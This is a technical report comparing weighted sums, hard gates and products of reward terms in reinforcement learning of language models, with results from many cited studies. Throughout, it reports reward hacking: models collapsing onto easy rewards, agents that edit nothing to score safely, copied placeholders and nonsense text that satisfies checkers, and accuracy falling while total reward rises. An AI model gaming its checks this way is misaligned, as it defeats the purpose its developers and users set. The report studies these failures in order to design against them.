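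The smaller model's collapse is odd because it lowered the weighted sum the model was trained on. After training on correctness alone, the model averaged 0.31 on the correctness reward and gave negative answers about 4% of the time. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its weighted sum is about 0.28. The collapsed model averaged at most 0.03 on correctness and always collected the reward for negative answers, for a weighted sum of about 0.13. The sum is much higher for the first model, so the fault lies in the training. Li, Woo and colleagues trace it to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If no response in a group is correct, the rewards are just 0 and 0.1, and dividing by their standard deviation gives the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1, so the small weight has no effect on hard problems.

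For a coding agent, the easy term may well be intent adherence. An agent that edits nothing never breaks the public interface, so it always gets $I = 1$ and $T = 0$. Suppose a real attempt at a hard bug succeeds 30% of the time and leaves the interface alone 80% of the time. The attempt earns an average of 1.1 under $I + T$, compared with 1 for doing nothing, but 1.9 under $2I + T$, compared with 2 for doing nothing. A developer who doubles the weight on intent to protect the user's limit could therefore end up training an agent that doesn't attempt hard bugs.

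### NVIDIA's comparison of weights and conditions

Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, compared two ways of giving the harder goal priority: reducing the weight of the easier one, or rewarding the easier one only when the model meets the harder one. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model, for 500 steps on competition mathematics, with 16 responses per problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. A response of at most 4,000 tokens earned a length reward, with a weight of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. In the conditional version, the response also had to be correct to earn the length reward.

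They ran every setting with GRPO and with GDPO, their own variant, which normalizes each reward separately before adding them. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of AIME problems, and 85.6% of its responses were over the limit. The table gives AIME accuracy after training, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

| Length reward | Weight | GRPO: accuracy / over limit | GDPO: accuracy / over limit |
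|---|---|---|---|
| Any short response | 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Any short response | 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% |
| Any short response | 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% |
| Any short response | 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% |
| Only if correct | 1.0 | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| Only if correct | 0.75 | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| Only if correct | 0.5 | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
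| Only if correct | 0.25 | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed how often the model went over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and under both algorithms the model went over less often at 0.5 than at 0.75. In every run with the plain length reward, the model also ended up less accurate on AIME than before training.

Adding the condition had a much larger effect. With GDPO and a weight of 1.0, it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. It also changed the course of training. A smaller model in the same study, trained with the plain reward, reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while its correctness dropped. When the 7B model was trained with the condition, its correctness dipped only slightly before recovering.

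The accuracy gain depended on the algorithm. Averaged over the study's five mathematics benchmarks, adding the condition at a weight of 1.0 raised accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4% under GDPO. Under GRPO, accuracy stayed at 68.3% while the share of over-length responses rose from 0.9% to 10.7%.

Correctness is the gating term in this experiment. A wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one earns 1 and a short correct one earns 2, which is the $T(1+I)$ pattern with length in place of intent. Length is only a stand-in because the developers, not a user, set the limit. If a user had set it, rewarding brevity only in correct answers would have made the model break the user's limit far more often. The experiment shows that such a condition can shift priority toward the gating term, which helps intent only if intent is that term.

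### What weights can still do

A defender of sums can point to the results at a weight of 0.25, where the share of AIME responses over the limit rose to 4.9% under GRPO and 3.9% under GDPO, so a small enough weight did change behavior. Under GRPO, accuracy also rose with each reduction in the weight, from 50.2% to 53.3%, though the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. Liu and colleagues say that the difference in weights has to be large enough to make up for the difference in difficulty, but they tested no weight below 0.25. Their experiment can't rule out that a plain weight of 0.1 or 0.05 would have given the same accuracy and length as the conditional reward, or a better combination.

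Li, Woo and colleagues calculate how small the easy term's weight must be in a simplified model of training with two competing habits. One habit always earns the easy reward and never the main one, and the other earns only the main reward, with probability $\rho$. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the second habit wins whenever the easy term's weight is less than $\rho$ times the main term's. For a task that real work solves 30% of the time, any ratio below 0.3 is safe. With the division, the limit at the same success rate falls to 0.21 if the model starts out mostly doing real work. If it starts out mostly taking the easy reward, even a ratio of 0.001 is too large. A training set also mixes easy and hard problems, so a single weight has to be small enough for the hardest ones and may then have little effect on the others.

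Weights also became more useful once Liu and colleagues added the condition. As they cut the weight from 1.0 to 0.25, the average share of responses over the limit rose under GRPO from 10.7% to 14.6%, 17.1% and 20.2%, and average accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.6%. A developer can therefore use a condition to set the priority and a weight to tune the remaining trade-off. Drawing on several failed training runs, *What Broke & Why* similarly recommends making correctness the dominant reward and gating the secondary terms behind it.

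Even then, the effect of a weight isn't always smooth. On AIME under GDPO, the share over the limit jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% when the weight was first cut, from 1.0 to 0.75, and then hardly moved with further cuts, reaching 32.1% and 32.8%. A developer who wanted about 20% would have had to search between 1.0 and 0.75, and couldn't have known that from the formula.

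## The case for a hard gate

A weighted sum usually lets a response make up for breaching a user's limit by scoring well on other terms, which is wrong when the user never agreed to that trade-off. For example, passing tests don't help people whose programs stop working because the public interface changed. A hard gate on intent gives a response that breaches the limit a reward of zero, however well it does otherwise.

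A gate also lets the developer make the limit absolute without rewarding the agent for giving up, which a heavy weight on intent can do. If a real attempt at a hard bug succeeds 30% of the time and leaves the interface alone 80% of the time, it averages 1.9 under $2I + T$, while editing nothing earns 2. Under the plain gate, the attempt averages 0.24 if the two outcomes are independent, while editing nothing earns zero because it completes nothing.

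The drawback of the plain gate is that it gives careful and careless failures the same reward, and on hard tasks it can leave groups of samples with no learning signal.

### Gating on the user's purpose

In instruction following, a response can satisfy every constraint that a script checks and still be useless. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and shows the format as `<<title>>`. A script that looks for paired brackets will accept a response that just copies the placeholder.

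Their training method, IFDecorator, scores a response in four steps.

1. Scripts check the limits that a program can test, such as length and format.
2. A judge model checks limits on things like style, using a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each one.
3. The judge model separately decides whether the response does what the user was asking for. This step, IntentCheck, also covers logic, fit to the type of request, and safety. Failing any one of these fails the whole check.
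4. The reward is 1 if the response passes everything and 0 otherwise.

In symbols, with each check equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail,

$$R = V_{\text{scripts}} \land V_{\text{criteria}} \land V_{\text{purpose}}$$

The copied placeholder passes the script but fails IntentCheck, so it gets no reward. A good title without the brackets also gets no reward. Everything in this formula belongs to $I$ in this report's notation, since the team removed mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks from the training data. The gate requires a response to meet both the user's stated limits and their unstated purpose, and neither has priority.

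To measure reward hacking, the team wrote trap instructions that invite shortcuts. Programs check the responses for known tricks, such as copied placeholders, empty list entries and a letter repeated to reach a word count. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions on which the model uses at least one trick. The traps aren't used in the reward, so training can't teach the model to evade them. The table lists the hack rate and the score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with limits that scripts can check.

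| Model | Training | IFEval | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None of this training | 72.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFDecorator | 83.7% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFDecorator without IntentCheck | 90.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None of this training | 79.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | IFDecorator | 87.4% | 7.6% |

The paper credits IntentCheck with reducing the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%, but those figures compare the 32B model before and after the whole training procedure, so they don't isolate the effect of the check. The 90.0% on IFEval belongs to the 7B model, so the comparable score is that model's 83.7% with the check, not the 32B model's 87.43%.

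On the 7B model, removing IntentCheck raised the IFEval score by 6.3 points but made the hack rate five times as high, at 27.6%. A developer who looked only at IFEval would have picked the worse model. The hack rate was 25.6% before training, so in this comparison the check mostly removed hacking that the model already did. Training can also make hacking much more frequent. When the reward used scripts alone, without judged criteria or IntentCheck, the 7B model's hack rate peaked at 65.74% during training. A penalty for drifting away from the original model didn't prevent high hack rates.

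The paper includes sample outputs from the 7B model trained without the check. One prompt asked the model to state, in capitals, the sentiment of a restaurant review, using at least two italicized parts and the letter "y" fewer than three times. The model answered "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY", which meets all three constraints but doesn't state a sentiment.

Judge size affected hacking less than general ability. When the 7B model was its own judge, training cut the hack rate substantially, and a 32B judge did only slightly better. On IFEval, the 7B model reached 81.9% with the 7B judge and 83.7% with the 32B judge. But the 7B model's average over 12 general benchmarks fell from 66.95 to 64.70 with the smaller judge and rose to 67.18 with the larger one. The 32B model, also judging itself, lost almost nothing on that average.

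Two other parts of the method had similar effects on the 7B model's IFEval score. Replacing the checklists with a single question lowered it to 79.5%. Keeping instructions that a 32B model had failed in all eight attempts lowered it to 79.1%, presumably because groups with no passing response provide no training signal.

None of these runs isolates the effect of the gate, because removing IntentCheck removes both the judge's verdict and the rule that a bad verdict zeroes the reward. The team didn't try adding the verdict as a weighted term instead. The results are therefore good evidence for checking the user's purpose, but much weaker evidence that the check has to be a gate. The hack rate also covers only tricks that the team had thought to look for.

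### Surge AI's regression gate

A gate can also protect what a user already has. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe how Surge AI, a company that builds training data, trained a coding agent with such a reward. Each task on an existing project has two groups of tests. One group checks the change that the task requests, and the other checks existing behavior that has to keep working. The reward is

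$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{requested checks passed}}{\text{all requested checks}} & \text{if every test of existing behavior passes} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the plain gate, with intent as the gating term and completion as a graded score. A session that passes 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but fails one of 100 tests of existing behavior scores 0.

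Mehta and colleagues argue that a hard gate prevents the model from exploiting a trade-off between new and existing behavior. If the developer had instead added the two pass rates, a gain in one could have offset a loss in the other.

| Requested checks passed | Existing tests passed | Gate | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 99 of 100 | 0 | 1.99 |
| 11 of 12 | 100 of 100 | 0.92 | 1.92 |
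| 3 of 12 | 100 of 100 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The sum ranks the session that broke a test first, because one broken test out of 100 lowers the total by only 0.01. For the 3-of-12 session to rank higher, existing behavior would need more than 75 times the weight of the requested change. It would need more than 100 times the weight to ensure that no gain on the requested change could outweigh a broken test. At that ratio, an agent that edits nothing gets about 99% of the maximum reward.

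The gate protects only behavior that the tests cover. Response B, which dropped the discount option, would score 0 if any existing test used the discount and full marks if none did. Surge AI's task authors wrote extra hidden tests of existing behavior for about half of these tasks, which cover more of that behavior but can't cover all of it.

The company trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, for one pass over 1,700 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, before and after training.

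| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

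Some of these intervals are wide because the benchmarks are small. SWE-Marathon, for example, has 20 tasks, and the gain there is four more solved. The improvement is clear when the results are pooled, with a gain of 7.0 points and an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, counting the overlapping Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 once.

The gate's contribution to this is unknown because there was one training run and no comparison run without the gate. Of the 1,700 tasks, 700 had no tests of existing behavior, so the gate never applied to them. The gate may also have had little to correct, since 84% of the original model's failed runs on DeepSWE already kept every test of existing behavior passing. Most of those failures came from missing part of the requested change. The paper doesn't give the corresponding figure for the trained model.

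The paper compares the two models on tasks that only the trained one solved. One task was to stop a website's pages from shifting as they load, while preserving the visible elements. The original model stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components. The trained model noted beforehand which elements had to stay, and kept them. The gate should encourage this behavior, but the researchers picked these cases from the trained model's new successes, so the cases can't show how often it happens.

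### Hard gates against soft ones

A fairer test changes only the gate. Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model to write programs that choose items from a list to maximize their total value while obeying strict rules. For example, some items require others, and some exclude each other.

The value of the chosen items has a weight of 0.7 in the reward, but it counts only if the choice breaks no rule. Layout and working code account for the other 0.3. A user would want the gate to work in this direction, with credit for success at the task depending on whether the rules are followed.

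The alternative version subtracted a fixed penalty from the value score for each broken rule, with a floor of zero, and kept the rest of the recipe the same. Across three training runs of each version, the model trained with the hard gate obeyed every rule on an average of 97.8% of test problems, compared with 57.4% for the model trained with the penalty.

The average shortfall from the best known solution was also far larger with the penalty, at 43.5% against 4.1% with the gate. But an invalid solution counts as a 100% shortfall, and 42.6% of the penalty-trained model's solutions were invalid, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. The gate increased the share of valid solutions but made little difference to their quality.

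This is the best evidence for a hard gate on limits, but it comes from one artificial problem. Massoudi and colleagues reported only one form of penalty, and a large enough penalty would behave like the gate. The method is also sensitive to how the reward scales the value score. When they changed only that scaling, the share of valid solutions fell to 70.4% and varied widely between runs. Conditions also suited the gate, since 85.8% of the groups of 64 responses contained at least one valid solution.

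A second comparison uses correctness as the gate. *H$^2$R* (2026) trains a 7B model on mathematics and adds credit for the reasoning process. Accuracy was 45.65% with a hard gate, which gives that credit only to correct answers, 41.30% with a soft gate, and 39.13% with no gate. The share of wrong answers with high process scores was 0%, 18.7% and 34.2%, respectively. The direction agrees with the other experiment, but the three accuracies are exactly what 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46 would give. If the test had only 46 problems, the hard gate's lead is two or three problems.

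*What Broke & Why* recommends a smooth gate instead of a hard one, multiplying the secondary terms by a smooth function of correctness, partly so that the reward stays differentiable. GRPO doesn't need that, because it uses only the reward's value, not its gradient. The book's better reason is that a smooth gate still distinguishes a nearly correct answer from a hopeless one. It also warns that gating too aggressively on a very hard task leaves the model with nothing to learn from.

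A hard gate works much better for a limit that the model either keeps or breaks than for a quality that comes in degrees, where the developer has to choose an arbitrary threshold. Li, Lou and colleagues tried gating their length reward on a reward model's score, using several thresholds. All the gated versions earned less task reward than the multiplicative one and produced overly short responses.

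### A small payment for keeping the limits

A small payment for keeping the limits breaks the plain gate's tie between responses B and C in favor of C. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, train models to reason in the language of the question, which many models fail to do when it isn't English. Their reward for these responses has three levels:

- 1 for a correct answer in the right language and format, without runaway repetition
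- 0.1 for a wrong answer that meets the same conditions
- 0 for anything else, including a correct answer in the wrong language

If $I$ is 1 when a response meets all the conditions and $T$ is 1 when the answer is correct, this is

$$R = I\,(0.1 + 0.9\,T)$$

In the running example, A gets a reward of 1, C gets 0.1, and B and D get 0. Suppose all the agent's attempts at a bug are like B, which fixes it by changing the interface, or C, which leaves the interface alone but fails to fix it. Under the plain gate, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. With the partial reward, attempts like C score above the group's average and attempts like B score below it, so training favors leaving the interface alone. On binary scores, any positive partial reward ranks the attempts in the same order as $I(1+T)$.

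The reward resembles the three-level one that Zhou and colleagues analyzed, which was equivalent to a weighted sum. That equivalence depended on correct answers always being well formatted. Here a model can easily answer correctly while breaking the language condition, for example by reasoning in English about a Korean question. When Liu, Wang and colleagues rewarded only correctness, their three models almost never kept to the question's language.

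One baseline compared with R3S adds its reward terms, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a response in the right language. When the target language is Korean, a correct answer in English therefore earns 1 and a wrong answer in Korean earns 0.1. On a multilingual mathematics benchmark, the smallest model trained this way on Korean answered 38.9% of questions correctly, but none of those correct answers kept to Korean. The same model trained with R3S answered 26.2% correctly, all in Korean.

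The summed reward favored switching from Korean to English. If the benchmark accuracies are a fair guide to training, English answers would earn about 0.39 on average under the sum, while R3S's less accurate Korean answers would earn about 0.36, including the bonus. Under the three-level reward, the English answers would earn nothing and the Korean ones about 0.34.

The additive bonus didn't usually fail like this. In the other 14 combinations of model and language on the same benchmark, nearly all the correct answers were in the right language. R3S scored higher than the additive bonus on correct answers in the right language in every combination, but it also trains on translation and gives the model hints on questions it can't answer. No run changes only the reward, so these results don't isolate the gate's effect either.

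Rewarding answers for staying within the limits brings back some of the danger of an easy term, because a model can earn the 0.1 without solving anything. R3S guards against this by sampling a new group with a hint whenever every answer in a group is wrong, and discarding the new group if its answers are all wrong too. The model is therefore never trained on a group of wrong answers whose rewards differ only because of the 0.1.

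It also helps to keep the reward for leaving the interface alone small. If that reward is $\varepsilon$, the total reward is $I(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)T)$, and the agent that edits nothing always earns $\varepsilon$. A real attempt that leaves the interface alone 80% of the time and independently succeeds with probability $p$ earns $0.8\,(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p)$ on average. To earn more than the agent that edits nothing, the attempt must succeed more than about 2.8% of the time when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and more than 25% of the time when $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which is equivalent to using $I(1+T)/2$.

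## The case for multiplying graded scores

A hard gate gives every response below its threshold the same reward. An agent that renames one rarely used option earns as little as an agent that deletes half the public interface, so the model can't learn that the first breach is less bad. A product of graded scores still gives zero for the worst breaches, but it lowers the reward gradually for milder ones. Suppose a judge model grades intent adherence by how serious the breach is:

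| What the agent did | $I$ | $T$ | Gate: $T$ if $I \ge 0.8$ | $I + T$ | $I \cdot T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug, left the interface alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fixed the bug, renamed a rarely used option | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Fixed the bug, deleted half the interface | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Edited nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum also separates the mild breach from the severe one, but it gives half the maximum reward to both the agent that deletes half the interface and the agent that edits nothing. The product gives both zero. It also has no threshold, so a small error by the judge can't move a response from full reward to none.

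This veto works only if the grader scores serious breaches near zero. A score that measures the share of things left unbroken is almost never that low. In the Surge AI example, multiplying the two pass rates gives 0.99 to the session that broke one test in 100 and 0.92 to the one that missed one requested check but broke nothing. Like the sum, the product wrongly ranks the session that broke a test higher.

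A product spares the developer from choosing weights. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a response's quality score by a score for how much it differs from the rest of its group, because the two scores have different scales and adding them could let one dominate. Doubling the scale of one score would double its weight in a sum, but in a product it doubles every reward in the group, which leaves their order and relative gaps unchanged. Adding a constant to a score can still cause problems. For example, if a judge never scores intent below 0.5, a failure on intent cannot bring the product to zero. Both scores must also be non-negative, since two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

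Products also favor balanced responses. *C-MORAL* (2026) trains a language model to improve drug molecules on several properties at once, and argues that averaging the scores leads the model to maximize an easy property and ruin another. This happens when balanced molecules have lower total scores than lopsided ones. Suppose the best available molecules score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two properties. A sum ranks either extreme, at 1.0, above the compromise, at 0.8, while a product ranks the compromise first, at 0.16 against zero. If the compromise scored 0.6 on both properties, both formulas would rank it first. *C-MORAL* uses the geometric mean, which is a root of the product and so ranks molecules in the same order. A mediocre compromise may suit a drug designer better than it suits a user who has set a firm limit.

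When scores are added, a model can raise its total reward while becoming less accurate. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics using an equally weighted sum of rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A wrong answer with the right format and length scores 2 out of 3 under this sum but would score 0 under a product.

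They didn't train with a product, though. Their remedy keeps the sum but raises the weight of any term that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. One model's average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adaptive weights. Format compliance was lower with the adaptive weights, at 70.2% against 94.4%.

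### OpenAI's safe-completions reward

OpenAI used a product of two graded scores to train GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe this method as a replacement for refusal training, which teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Refusal training can be brittle. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave detailed figures for igniting a fireworks material from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

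The new reward grades what the response contains:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance, with borderline, low-severity violations in between. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. Safety takes the place of $I$, although the developer sets the limit rather than the user. Helpfulness is close to $T$.

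Under the policy, the model may answer some requests only in part. For example, it may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions for stealing a car. The scores below are invented to show how the reward applies to such a request.

| Response | $s$ | $h$ | $h \cdot s$ | $h + s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Overview that includes one usable detail | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
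| Broad overview of well-known methods | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The broad overview gets the highest reward because leaving out the instructions lowers helpfulness by only 0.3, while including them reduces the safety score to zero. A bare refusal gets zero reward, so the model can't do well just by refusing. If the request is harmless, a full answer has $s = 1$ and the reward equals its helpfulness. If the policy forbids any direct answer, the best option is a refusal with good alternatives.

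A sum also ranks the broad overview first in this example, but unlike the product, it gives the instructions and the bare refusal more than half the reward of the best response. The product ranks the overview with the usable detail above the fully safe refusal, 0.48 to 0.40, so it doesn't suit a developer who considers any violation worse than any refusal. A gate that required $s = 1$ would rank the refusal higher.

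To test the method, OpenAI trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, one using refusal training and the other using safe-completions. The whole evaluation used a random sample of 2,000 real prompts. Human reviewers who had not seen the company's policy compared the two models' responses to the requests about illicit behavior in that sample.

| Human judgment | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
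|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Average safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% |

The safe-completions model also gave 33% fewer clearly unsafe responses. The safety gain is small but statistically significant, and the helpfulness gain is large. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader model rated the two models about equally safe and scored the safe-completions model's safe responses roughly half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. However, the safe-completions model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behavior.

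The experiment is good evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication. The method also changed the worked examples that the model learns from before reinforcement learning, so that they show partial answers and refusals with alternatives. The reward also grades different things, including the value of those alternatives. OpenAI didn't report a run that kept these changes but added $h$ and $s$ instead of multiplying them, or gated $h$ on $s$. Its comparison of GPT-5 with o3 isolates the effect even less, because the two models differ in many other ways.

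### How a product scales the second signal

The work on answer length by Li, Lou and colleagues comes closer to explaining what multiplication does. Their method, GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), multiplies the task reward by a length factor:

$$R = T \cdot S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the response's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\alpha = 0.33$, a response of average length keeps about 75% of its task reward, and one twice as long keeps about 60%.

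GRPO starts by subtracting the group's average reward. Let $\mu_T$ and $\mu_S$ be the group averages of $T$ and $S$. For a sum with weight $\lambda$ on length, the result is

$$(T + \lambda S) - (\mu_T + \lambda \mu_S) = (T - \mu_T) + \lambda\,(S - \mu_S)$$

A response that is shorter than its peers gets the same bonus, $\lambda(S - \mu_S)$, whether it is right or wrong. For the product, first split $S$ into its average and its deviation from that average:

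$$T S = \mu_S T + T\,(S - \mu_S)$$

The group's average of $TS$ is $\mu_T \mu_S + c$, where $c$ is the covariance of $T$ and $S$, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Subtracting it gives

$$TS - (\mu_T \mu_S + c) = \mu_S\,(T - \mu_T) + T\,(S - \mu_S) - c$$

The covariance is the same for every response in the group. The product multiplies the length deviation by $T$, whereas the sum multiplied it by a fixed $\lambda$, so length matters more for responses that do the task well. GRPO then divides every result in the group by the same standard deviation, which doesn't change this pattern.

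Suppose two correct answers have $S = 0.8$ and $S = 0.7$, and two wrong answers have the same scores. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum is 1.8 and 1.7 for the correct answers and 0.8 and 0.7 for the wrong ones, so it rewards the shorter wrong answer more than the longer one. The product is 0.8 and 0.7 for the correct answers and 0 for both wrong ones, so it rewards brevity only among correct answers.

Scaling a length reward by correctness makes sense, because nobody benefits from a shorter wrong answer. Scaling is less appropriate for a limit the user has set. In $I \cdot T$, the intent score $I$ is multiplied by task completion $T$, so the intent signal is weakest on hard tasks, where the agent seldom completes much. Even when a repair fails, the user still cares whether it broke the public interface.

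The table shows results on two years of the AIME competition for a 7-billion-parameter model. Tokens are the average per answer.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 52.4% | 13,213 | 39.4% | 14,032 |
| GRPO without length control | 57.1% | 11,079 | 44.7% | 12,540 |
| GR3 | 60.1% | 7,923 | 46.9% | 8,582 |

GR3 used 28% fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO on the 2024 problems and 32% fewer on the 2025 ones, with slightly higher accuracy on both. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter, but they didn't test this separately. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, GR3 used about a third fewer tokens than GRPO and scored slightly lower (41.6 against 42.4).

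They also trained with a sum of the reward terms. At every weight they tried, the model quickly shortened its answers and the task reward fell. But correctness in mathematics is pass-or-fail, so the product acts as a gate, and these results support gating as much as multiplying graded scores.

The chat experiments are a better test of grading because their reward model scores each response on a continuous scale. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.2 before training, 90.6 after GRPO and 92.8 after GR3. GRPO doubled the average response length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, while GR3 kept it nearly unchanged at 1,178.

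In the chat experiments, the versions with a thresholded gate did worse even than GRPO without length control, and one likely reason is that the reward dropped at the threshold. The reward was $T$ below a threshold $\tau$, but above it the gate added a length penalty, making the reward $T + (S - 1)$. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $S = 0.75$, a response at $T = 0.49$ gets 0.49, while a better one at $T = 0.51$ gets only 0.26. Multiplying $T$ by $S$ gives 0.37 and 0.38, which keeps the better response ahead. The drop was only about 0.001 at the chat setting, but that can still reverse the order of responses with nearly equal scores. A gate on intent that switches on a reward above its threshold would raise the total there instead, but this experiment didn't test one.

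Multiplying removes the weight $\lambda$, but $\alpha$ still needs tuning. The team used $\alpha = 0.33$ for mathematics and code, about 250 times the 0.00133 they used for chat. They chose $\alpha$ in a short trial at the start of training, to find the largest value at which a top-scoring response of average length almost always kept a non-negative advantage. At $\alpha = 1$, answers became much shorter but accuracy improved little over the original model.

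### Sums and products compared directly

Several studies have changed a product to a sum while keeping most of the recipe the same. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, trained an assistant for financial advisers that answers questions by calling software tools. The reward includes a correctness score:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{parameters}}$$

$S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the assistant calls a tool that doesn't exist and 1 otherwise. $S_{\text{coverage}}$ is the share of required tools it called, and $S_{\text{parameters}}$ is the accuracy of the inputs it gave them. Adding the three scores instead of multiplying them raised the tool-error rate from 15% to 22% and lowered task completion from 88% to 80%. Liu attributes this to the model learning to make up for choosing the wrong tool with accurate inputs.

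Adding the graded scores did no better than a pass-or-fail reward, which gave 21% errors and 82% completion. So graded scores helped only when Liu multiplied them. The evidence is limited to 500 of the company's own queries, which other researchers can't obtain.

Only the correctness score is a product. The total reward is the sum of the format, correctness and efficiency scores, worth up to 1 each, minus 10 if the response breaks a financial regulation. That large penalty gives compliance priority. Arithmetically, any penalty above 3 would rank every violation below every compliant response, but Liu found that a penalty of 5 wasn't enough in practice.

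Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Memory*, trained a smart-home assistant that has to remember what users like. A judge model answers three yes-or-no questions about each output:

- Does it match the correct command on essentials such as the device, the room and the settings?
- Does it preserve the logic of the request, such as "when the washing machine starts" as opposed to "start the washing machine"?
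- Does it avoid storing or using memories that it shouldn't?

The reward multiplies the three verdicts, so one "no" makes that part of the reward zero. Replacing the product with a sum lowered accuracy from 61.95% to 57.33%, a loss of 18 of the 389 test cases. With the product, the model got 19 more requests right among those that depend on a stored memory, but two fewer among those to add or delete a memory.

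The sum runs from 0 to 3 and the product from 0 to 1, so a second reward term, for confidence in choosing the right type of action, counted for less in the version with the sum. This probably explains only a small part of the drop, because removing the second term entirely from the version with the product lowered performance by about one point. The verdicts are binary, so the study supports requiring every verdict to be positive but provides little evidence about graded scores.

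*SAIL-RL* (2025) trains an image question-answering model to decide whether each question needs step-by-step reasoning. The reward is the product of three scores, which rate that decision, the quality of the reasoning and the answer. One of them, the reasoning score, is graded. It is the average of three yes-or-no verdicts, so it can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Multiplying the decision, reasoning and answer scores instead of averaging them raised accuracy by 3.3, 3.1 and 2.3 points on three benchmarks.

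### When a product fails

In one study, neither formula worked well. Yu (2026), in *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding*, trained a model to find the moments in short finance videos that steer viewers toward fraud. The model has to mark when each one occurs and assign it to one of four classes. The score for timing, IoU, divides the time that the predicted and true segments share by the total time they cover, so it is zero if they don't overlap. Yu compared

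$$R_{\text{product}} = \text{IoU} \times (0.3 + 0.7\,C), \qquad R_{\text{sum}} = \text{IoU} + C$$

where $C$ is the classification score.

With the product, the model learned to locate events but tended to assign them to the most common class, which accounts for about 62% of events. In the run with detailed results, it found only 7% of events in the rarest class. Yu reports, without giving figures, that with the sum, classification was more balanced but the model stopped improving at locating events.

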